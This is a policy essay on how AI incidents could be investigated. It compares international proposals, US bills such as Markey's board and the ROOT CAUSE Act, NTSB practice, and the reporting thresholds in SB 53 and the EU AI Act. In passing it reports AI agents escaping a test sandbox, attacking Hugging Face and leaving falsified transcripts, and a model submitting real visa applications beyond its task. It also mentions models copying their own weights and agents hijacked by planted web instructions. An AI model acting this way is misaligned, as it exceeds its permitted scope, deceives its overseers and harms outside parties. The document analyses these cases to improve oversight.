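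Ho and colleagues outline four institutions, of which the Advanced AI Governance Organization is closest to the IAIO. It would set international standards and help states apply them, and it might monitor compliance, alone or with industry groups. Its members could be governments alone or could include companies and others. Two of the other institutions would have little to do with incidents. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together for joint work on safety.

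Ho and colleagues also list eight functions that international institutions could perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, but investigating incidents is not one of them. The omission is understandable, since there had been few incidents to investigate by 2023. Ho and colleagues worry that the AI Safety Project might not get adequate access to companies' models. Companies would have more reason to refuse access to people investigating what went wrong than to researchers who came to help.

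### National authorities under an international body

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) came closer to aviation's division of labour. IDAIS brings leading scientists together, and its statements matter partly because Chinese and Western researchers sign the same text. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the statement issued after the 2024 meeting in Venice.

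In that statement the scientists asked each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders and, ideally, cooperate with the other authorities (Fortune, 2024). According to Portside, the authorities would also register AI systems and agree on warning signs, such as a system that copies itself or deliberately deceives its creators. In the longer term, an international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of preparedness measures, namely "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Tripwires here are warning signs that the parties agree on in advance, so that they do not have to argue about what one means when it appears.

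In this scheme, the authorities in A, B and C would each handle the hospital case in their own jurisdiction, and the international body would make sure that all three had prepared. "Respond" is a loose word, because an authority may respond only by switching a system off. The scientists would also have needed to settle how C gets the records that A holds.

According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, a later IDAIS statement recommends "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI systems must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

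### The proposals of 2026

After the summer's break-ins, national leaders took up ideas that had mostly been confined to researchers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration at the United Nations on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has signatories from 20 states. Some outlets reported 22 countries, which is the number of signatories, but two of those are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among them, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

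The leaders want mandatory testing before companies release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so the states would meet when a model became dangerous enough, whether or not it had harmed anybody. The model in the hospital case might be well below any threshold, and the institution would then have no reason to convene. For C, the useful part of the declaration is the shared reporting of incidents, but the leaders did not assign that to the new institution.

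Companies have mostly asked for standards too. In May, OpenAI called for a global body led by the United States. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A standards body would be easy for the companies to accept, because they employ many of the people qualified to write the standards.

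Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, are promoting a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. In September Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they behave as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would also have mechanisms for reporting incidents, according to BetaKit. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent, days after Canada's government disclosed what it described as an AI-enabled attack on its own systems. He would not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

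Such a board could have tested the model in the hospital case before the broker used it, and might have noticed the habit with passwords. But if its test had missed the habit, the board would be a poor choice to investigate the death, because that test would be one of the possible causes.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat. The Chinese government presented it mainly as a way to share AI more widely and bring national rules closer together. An organisation like this could eventually host common standards for investigations, as ICAO does, but China did not propose it for investigating incidents.

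### Inspectors

The proposals for verification come closest to giving an international body the power to compel evidence. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, although he wants to keep other options open. Støre was looking to the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused. The IAEA is a precedent because its inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that the inspected states have signed, which shows that states have accepted foreign inspectors around technology at least as sensitive as a language model.

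An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes that states limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and lower the limit as algorithms improve. An international commission would monitor compliance, and would probably need the right to inspect data centres or their records. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer. They did not specify what the red lines should be.

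Verification and investigation overlap, but inspectors report whether a site complies with a rule, while investigators work backwards from an event and may well conclude that everybody followed the rules and the rules were inadequate. If IAEA-style inspectors visited the developer in A after the hospital death, they might confirm that the model was below the computing limit and had passed its tests. They would have access to some of the relevant records, but finding out why the agent used the password would not be part of their task.

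Inspectors also depend on others to act. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may not act. Their own scheme relies on national regulators partly because a regulator can respond quickly to a breach. Ho and colleagues think that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that the great powers might accept some monitoring out of a shared interest in safety.

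### Powers and membership compared

Of the bodies in the table, the scientists' register goes furthest on publication, because incidents would become public whether or not the company agreed.

| Proposal | Main job | Members | Entering premises or compelling evidence | What would become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | Certify states' oversight of AI | States; experts and civil society on the board | Monitors companies only where a state wants it | Which states hold a certificate |
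| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | Set standards and help states apply them | Governments, perhaps with companies and others | Possible audits | Certificates or licences, if it audits |
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | Assess the science | Governments | None | Its assessments |
| IDAIS international body (2024) | Ensure that states prepare for emergencies | States, through national AI authorities | None described; national authorities respond to incidents | Not specified |
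| Institution in the Finnish–Norwegian declaration (September 2026) | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | UN member states | Depends on the form of verification | Not specified |
| US–China channel (September 2026) | Exchange messages about incidents | United States and China | None | Nothing, unless the two governments agree |
| Canada's technology stability board (September 2026) | Evaluate models before release | Under discussion with the G7 | Not specified | Not specified |
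| Scientists' containment body (October 2026) | Set containment standards and register failures | Not specified | None; companies must report | Incident reports, eventually |
| Mechanism in the Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Still to be explored | Nine governments and nine companies signed | None | Non-sensitive results of evaluations |
| Compliance commission in the treaty letter | Monitor limits on computing power | Parties to the treaty | Would probably need inspection rights | Not specified |

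### Who could investigate the hospital case

States could sign a treaty giving an international team the power to investigate. Its members would have the right to enter the developer's offices, copy the broker's transcripts and interview staff in A, B and C. This would help C, which may have nobody able to read a training record. It would also reduce the risk that A protects its own company.

Trade secrets are the obvious difficulty. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading AI companies' technology. They would leave contact with the companies to national regulators, so that a state with an advanced AI industry could keep its secrets within its borders. An investigator would need even more sensitive material than a monitor, since the cause of the hospital break-in may lie in the training details that the developer's competitors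 would most like to see. A government that hesitates to let foreign inspectors count chips is very unlikely to show them those details.

Alternatively, national investigators could work under common rules, as they do in aviation. A's investigator would question the developer, B's would secure the broker's transcripts, and C's would investigate the hospital. Each would use powers granted by its own parliament, and the international body would only write the rules for cooperation. The IAIO could even enforce those rules if states made having an independent investigator that shares evidence a condition of certification. Trager and colleagues do not propose this, but their scheme would allow it. The organisation's shared staff could help a state like C, much as one country's laboratory now reads another's flight recorders.

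The rules would still have to settle who leads. In aviation, the state where the accident happened leads, which makes sense because the wreckage is usually there. After an AI incident, the state that suffers the harm may hold the least evidence. In this case, C has a dead patient and some network logs. If A led instead, it would be close to the evidence, but also to the company and the politicians who are proud of it. C could lead and still get the evidence it needed if the rules obliged A and B to preserve the records at once and hand them over on request. B would have thirty days to secure the transcript before the broker deleted it.

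## Designs for a national investigator and its independence

Common rules for sharing evidence would not help state C if state A had nobody to collect any. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no investigator of AI incidents, but in autumn 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to create one. One would set up a separate board with subpoena power, and the other would put a board inside an agency that already defends government networks. Other proposals include a smaller design for the state of Utah and a scheme from a software industry group.

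An investigator has to be independent of the developers whose systems it examines, the regulators who allowed those systems to operate, and the head of government, who may not welcome its findings. The proposed designs differ considerably in how well they secure this independence.

### The idea before the bills

In November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published *The Dangers of Faulty, Biased, or Malicious Algorithms Requires Independent Oversight* in the journal PNAS. He described three kinds of oversight. Reviewers would examine the plans for a major system before anyone built it, inspectors would monitor it in use, and an independent body would analyse any disaster. For the last task he proposed a national safety board for algorithms, modelled on the NTSB. His 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* spreads oversight more widely, among regulators, auditors,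 insurers and professional bodies.

Of the three jobs, only analyzing disasters is a safety investigation. A board that did all three would sometimes have to investigate why its own reviewers had approved the plans.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concentrated on how information about accidents would be reported and shared. In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner recommended that the US government help organisations share information about accidents and near misses, fund safety research, invest in standards and testing, and work with other countries. In CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a more detailed scheme, under which companies would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the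 public could also send in reports.

Meanwhile the federal government had built something closer to an investigator for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). This panel of government and industry experts was set up under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in February 2022. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the panel into law and kept it inside the department. In written testimony to a Senate committee in January 2024, Trey Herr of American University said the CSRB as it then stood should not be taken as the final version, and noted that the first body to investigate civil aviation accidents dates from the 1920s (Herr 2024). The two bills of 2026 are, in effect, competing attempts at the next version.

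### Markey's board and the ROOT CAUSE Act

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. He argued that the public was learning about the summer's attacks "piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their own failures. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board that would coordinate with the secretary of commerce and employ its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts.

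Markey's bill covers attacks, near misses, sector-wide weaknesses and failures of regulatory oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, it would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, so it combines Shneiderman's investigator with part of CSET's reporting scheme.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the House of Representatives on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

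The table compares their main provisions with the NTSB's.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Separate board, coordinating with the secretary of commerce | Inside CISA | Separate agency |
| Members | Five, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years; at most three from one party | The bill sets rules on membership | Five, on the same terms as in Markey's bill |
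| Opening a case | Remit covers attacks, near misses and gaps in oversight | Majority vote, under published criteria | Must investigate every civil aircraft accident |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | The bill sets rules on access to information | Subpoenas |
| Output | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Root causes and recommendations, with protection for sensitive material | Public reports with a probable cause and recommendations |
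| Power to regulate or assign liability | None | None | None |
| Introduced | September 2026 | November 2026 | In operation since 1967 |

The two boards would do similar work, and neither could fine anybody. The most important difference in their daily operation may be how a case begins. The law requires the NTSB to investigate air crashes, whereas under the ROOT CAUSE Act, a majority of the board has to vote for an investigation. The vote is practical because a small board could not examine every cyber incident in the country, but it also lets members avoid an embarrassing case by doing nothing. The published criteria that ExecutiveGov describes would help, because a journalist or a senator could compare a rejected case with them and ask for an explanation.

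A simple improvement would be to require the board to investigate the worst cases and let its members vote on the rest. For example, the board would have to open a case if an agent shut down a hospital, but its members could vote on whether to investigate an agent that read some files on a public server.

Conflicts of interest will be harder to manage than in aviation. The ROOT CAUSE Act would include rules on them, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and federal ethics law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. But many of the people who can read a training record have worked for one of a few developers and were paid partly in shares. A former Boeing engineer can easily sell her shares in the company, but shares in a private AI company may be very hard to sell. A board member who held such shares would have to stay out of that company's cases,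 and probably its competitors' too, until she sold them. Two or three such members could leave a five-member board with too few votes for a convincing majority in the cases that matter most.

Money is another weak point. In their accounts of the bills, Johnson and ExecutiveGov do not mention how either board would get its budget. The NTSB must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and under the US Code no other agency can require approval of the request first. This does not guarantee the money, but it lets Congress see what the investigators requested before the White House makes any cuts.

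The US Chemical Safety Board shows that an investigator can lack reliable support even when its legal independence is not in doubt. Congress created the board in 1990 to investigate chemical accidents, on much the same model as the NTSB, but it did not start work until 1998. For more than a year from the spring of 2020, it had only one member. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing it.

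Congress has little time left to create either AI board, because its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and a member must reintroduce it. Luttrell did not run for re-election, so his bill would need a new lead sponsor in the next Congress.

Markey's prospects seem better because Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, though, and a board that deals with both cybersecurity and AI would cross several of those. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations of AI companies and new rules from January. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), a report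 on the hearing, mentions neither board. It does mention an outline for a bill that would make developers publish safety frameworks and pay penalties for violations, but this would not change how investigations are done.

### Utah's office and the industry's exchange

A state could start sooner and on a smaller scale. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, designed a procedure for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out AI products with exemptions from some rules while officials watch. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes how officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root cause together when a generative AI system causes direct harm. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to share the findings with the public.

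The Utah office has no subpoena power, but it can get around this by asking companies to cooperate in return for an exemption. This works only for companies that want an exemption. It doesn't cover an out-of-state developer that has signed no agreement with Utah, even if its model malfunctions in a Utah hospital.

The weakness is that the office helping to investigate also grants the exemptions. If a health chatbot in the sandbox gave dangerous advice partly because the office had waived a rule, its officials would have to help write a finding against themselves. Sipics modelled her design on aviation and health care, and aviation solved this problem by moving investigators out of the regulator. That may be too expensive for a small state office, but Utah could bring in an outside chair for any case that involves one of its own waivers.

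The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would let companies and other organisations share what they had learned from AI incidents, mainly security incidents. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published it in the summer of 2026.

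In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, compares SAFE with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. He once used the system to report himself for entering restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. The report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the matter. NASA protected his identity, and because he had filed promptly, he got limited immunity for an accidental violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but any pilot can read the database and the bulletins NASA draws from it.

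SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Under its draft, some findings may eventually become public, subject to safety considerations. Accascina worries that a company could cite safety to withhold findings that would only embarrass it or hurt its sales. He would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company can review.

A private exchange also cannot offer anything like immunity. Justin Philip Flores, who commented on the article, doubted that lawmakers would grant it to AI companies after a summer of break-ins. Accascina conceded this but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. Such a record has some value, since engineers at one developer could learn in a week about a flaw that another had found. But as an investigator, SAFE fails the first test of independence, because the organisations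 whose systems failed would run it.

### Developers as parties

Keeping developers out altogether would not work either. Nobody outside OpenAI knew in July why its test environment had a route to the internet, and an investigator who refused to talk to OpenAI's engineers would have taken months to work out what they could explain in an afternoon. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit wary of new AI rules, told the House hearing in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". If he is right, the most important witnesses are the people who designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

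The NTSB deals with this through the party system. It invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and they have useful technical knowledge. An NTSB investigator directs their experts. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. Parties may propose findings to the board, but they do not write the analysis or vote on the cause. They may not release information about the investigation without the NTSB's approval.

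The NTSB does enforce that last rule. In 2018 Tesla published its own account of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, involving a car that had been using its Autopilot driver-assistance software, and the NTSB removed the company as a party. (Tesla said it had withdrawn.) In 2024 a Boeing executive talked to journalists about the investigation of a door panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX. The board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the investigative material and barred it from asking questions at the hearing. Both companies still had to hand over evidence. Losing a party's privileges hurts a company because its experts can no longer see the evidence early and correct mistakes.

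Information that a party does not share is much harder to detect. TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited. Heat from air-conditioning units beneath the tank made the vapour more flammable. Boeing had studied the heating of the same tank in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but the NTSB did not receive the study until 1999, almost three years into the investigation. Boeing called the delay an oversight, explaining that the study came from the military side of the company.

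The delay probably did not misdirect the investigation, since by December 1996 the NTSB had already recommended insulation between fuel tanks and the equipment that heated them. But investigators spent years and a great deal of money establishing facts about the tank that were already covered in a report held by one of the parties.

AI developers could do the same without acting in bad faith. A large developer runs thousands of tests, and a team working on an incident in July may not know that another team saw the same behaviour in March. News of the agents' message board spread just as slowly inside OpenAI. An investigator could ask every party to certify, under penalty, that it had searched for earlier tests, alarms and internal warnings related to the incident. The search would have to cover the whole company, including the teams that build systems for the military.

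The NTSB had by then asked the research organisation RAND to examine its methods. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), RAND found that the parties to a major investigation are often the companies that victims' families will sue, and that this conflict of interest can damage the integrity of the investigation or at least people's confidence in it. It also found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and depended on the parties for knowledge they lacked. RAND recommended keeping the party system and adding independent expertise from universities and government laboratories, especially in complex cases.

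An AI investigator would need that addition from the first day. A model's developer may be the only organisation that has ever trained a system of that kind, and its competitors, the obvious source of second opinions, have an interest in the result. The in-house engineers in Markey's bill would help, as would agreements with universities and non-profits such as METR, signed before any incident. The victims should also be parties, so that engineers at a company like Hugging Face could check their view of why the agents acted as they did against the developer's transcripts.

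### Regulators as neighbours

CISA is a convenient place to house a board because it already has security staff, classified facilities and contacts with the companies that run power grids and water systems. A new agency would need years to build these. This is presumably why the sponsors of the ROOT CAUSE Act chose CISA.

CISA also has a growing role in the events that the board would investigate. In June 2026 it issued a binding directive ordering civilian agencies to prioritise software repairs by risk. One of the three bills that House Republicans introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would have CISA give agencies guidance and technical assistance to secure the AI agents on their networks. Another would write into law the role of DHS, acting through CISA, as the lead agency for protecting the information technology sector.

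If Congress passed the whole package, the board might have to find fault with CISA, which would house it and perhaps pay its staff. For example, an AI agent at a federal agency might leak tax records after the agency followed mistaken CISA guidance on what the agent could access. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to end a very similar arrangement.

Markey's board would have less of this problem, but would not avoid it entirely. It would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department includes CAISI. If CAISI had tested a model and missed a dangerous behavior, the board would have to examine that test. "Coordinate" could mean sharing a laboratory or showing the secretary a draft. Congress could settle this by giving the department the role that aviation law gives the FAA, which can join an investigation but has no say in determining the cause.

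Government agencies also use AI, so they will sometimes be the operator in an incident. The inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture found that 73 of the department's 82 identified uses of AI lacked authorisation to operate, according to ExecutiveGov. If one of those systems failed badly, a board would be investigating a cabinet department that had not followed the government's own security procedures.

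### The president's power of removal

Members of an investigative board are most at risk of dismissal when their findings embarrass the person who can remove them. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of the CSRB, which was then investigating the Chinese-backed Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone networks. DHS had created the board without a statute of its own, so no law protected its members from dismissal. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back.

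The NTSB's members have more legal protection. The US Code allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. But in May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chairman, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and he sued.

The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, which may prevent a court from enforcing such a clause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed members of the Federal Trade Commission to be removed only on the same three grounds. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court read that precedent narrowly. It said Congress could still protect from removal the members of an expert board that did not wield substantial executive power, as well as some lower-ranking officials with limited duties.

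In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump's dismissals of members of several other boards take effect while the members sued. In December it heard argument in the case of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* altogether. By then, a removal clause in a new statute was already a doubtful guarantee of independence.

An AI investigator would have a better claim to protection than the Federal Trade Commission does, because the commission writes rules and sues companies, while an investigator can only publish a report and recommend changes. A government lawyer would answer that compelling testimony is also an exercise of executive power. The subpoena power that makes Markey's board useful could then count against its members in court, though I suspect the court would give more weight to the board's lack of enforcement power.

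None of this helps if the statute does not restrict removal, because courts then generally presume that the president can dismiss an official at will. A fixed term changes little, because the Supreme Court held in *Parsons v. United States* (1897) that a president could remove an official before the term ended. The five-year terms in Markey's bill would not protect members without a separate clause restricting removal, and Johnson does not report one. The party limit also would not force a president to fill the seats that his own party cannot take. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Trump would choose all five initial members, although the Democratic majority in the Senate could reject them.

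Whether Congress can protect the ROOT CAUSE board's members from dismissal depends on who appoints them. If the secretary of homeland security does, they may count as lower-ranking officials, whom Congress has more freedom to protect. Oddly, the board with the weaker position inside the government could then have the more secure members. But the secretary could still reassign their staff. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, has presented the bill and its companions as support for the administration's work on AI security, which suggests that independence from the president was not the main concern.

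Congress could also avoid the question by appointing the members itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a commission with members chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce the law, but could gather information and investigate. Congressional leaders chose nine of the ten members of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had subpoena power. Party leaders, who also have friends in the industry, would choose the members of a permanent AI board on this model, but the president could not dismiss those members for an unwelcome finding. The board might still need the Justice Department's help when a company ignored a subpoena.

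## Which events would be investigated

An investigative board needs a rule for when to open a case. Legislators have so far written rules mostly for reporting AI incidents, but a rule for investigations would have to settle the same questions: what kind of harm counts, how severe it must be, whether near misses count, whether it matters that the system was still in training or testing, and whether the board can choose which cases to open.

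### How the NTSB's cases begin

American law has different rules for each kind of transport about which accidents must be investigated. The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it chooses which road crashes to investigate, because about 40,000 people die on the roads each year and no agency could investigate every crash. Under the US Code, it must investigate railway accidents that kill someone or cause substantial property damage, and almost any accident involving a passenger train. Significant environmental damage is enough to require an investigation of a pipeline accident. A catch-all clause also lets the NTSB investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

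The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents that happen during testing, such as the 2011 crash of a Gulfstream G650 business jet on a test flight in New Mexico, which killed all four people on board. Some AI laws and bills, by contrast, exclude events that happen during tests.

People disagree much more about what counts as an AI incident than about what counts as an aircraft accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. An aircraft's owner can appeal against a finding that an event was an accident, unless somebody died. Given the disagreement, AI developers would probably want a similar right.

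### Actions that nobody instructed

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on training and testing advanced agents. The guidance, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, bases its definition of an incident on control instead of harm. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

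In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) counts an event as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. His example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, so a threshold based on harm would have missed the episode.

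The guidance does not count hijackings as control incidents, which would be a poor rule for an investigator. If an outsider hijacks an agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page it reads, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. This distinction is useful for sorting incidents afterwards. But Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent had attacked it, let alone whether someone had hijacked the agent, and an investigator would have to open the case to find out.

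### California's threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

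- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
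- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

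Nobody was hurt in the breach, and no known estimate of the damage comes near a billion dollars, so the breach could qualify only under the definition's deception provision. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of that provision in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it uncertain whether any of them was met. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might have just used every available means to finish their tasks. The test measured hacking skill, so the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exemption more broadly and reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because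 a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

Snow spoke sixteen days before METR and Redwood's investigators published their report. The report describes falsified transcripts, which make the deception part easier to argue, but documenting them took outside researchers with access to OpenAI's records. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a reporting law should produce this kind of information, but SB 53 requires the developer to have it before the duty to report begins.

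Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little from the report. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public could not have requested a copy, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services says its first annual report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. That annual report may be short. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

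New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same weakness, since according to Arnold and Llerena they define a critical safety incident in the same words. An earlier version of the New York bill required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

SB 53 also leaves out most of the companies that use AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that openly available models and the agents built on them urgently need independent reporting too. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. An investigator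 with the same limits could not examine an outbreak of such a worm unless a large developer's model was involved.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU AI Act sets a lower bar. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
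- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough for an incident to count as serious. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

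A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of the company, so the Hugging Face breach fits it much better than anything in SB 53. A developer must report an incident even if it only suspects that its model was reasonably likely to have been involved.

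The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and most of the agents in the breach ran on such a model. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but it could more easily have argued that it had no duty to if GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, had not also been involved.

A separate reporting duty covers AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in sensitive fields like education and justice. The EU has postponed most obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A company that deploys an ordinary purchasing agent on the internet might therefore not have to report incidents to anyone, even after 2028.

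### The exemption for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents within 15 days and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Ignoring an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

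An incident generally counts only if it happens outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill happened during ExploitGym, a structured test, so it might not have qualified for a shutdown order.

Some exemption makes sense because developers run thousands of tests to see whether their models will lie or attack a dummy server, and they want the models to fail there. If each failure could bring a federal order, companies would have an incentive to test less. A better exemption would cover only behaviour that the test was meant to provoke and that stayed inside the test environment. It would cover an agent's attack on the dummy server but not a subsequent attack on Hugging Face.

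Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank in September 2026, addresses most of these gaps. It asks policymakers to:

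1. make developers report near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
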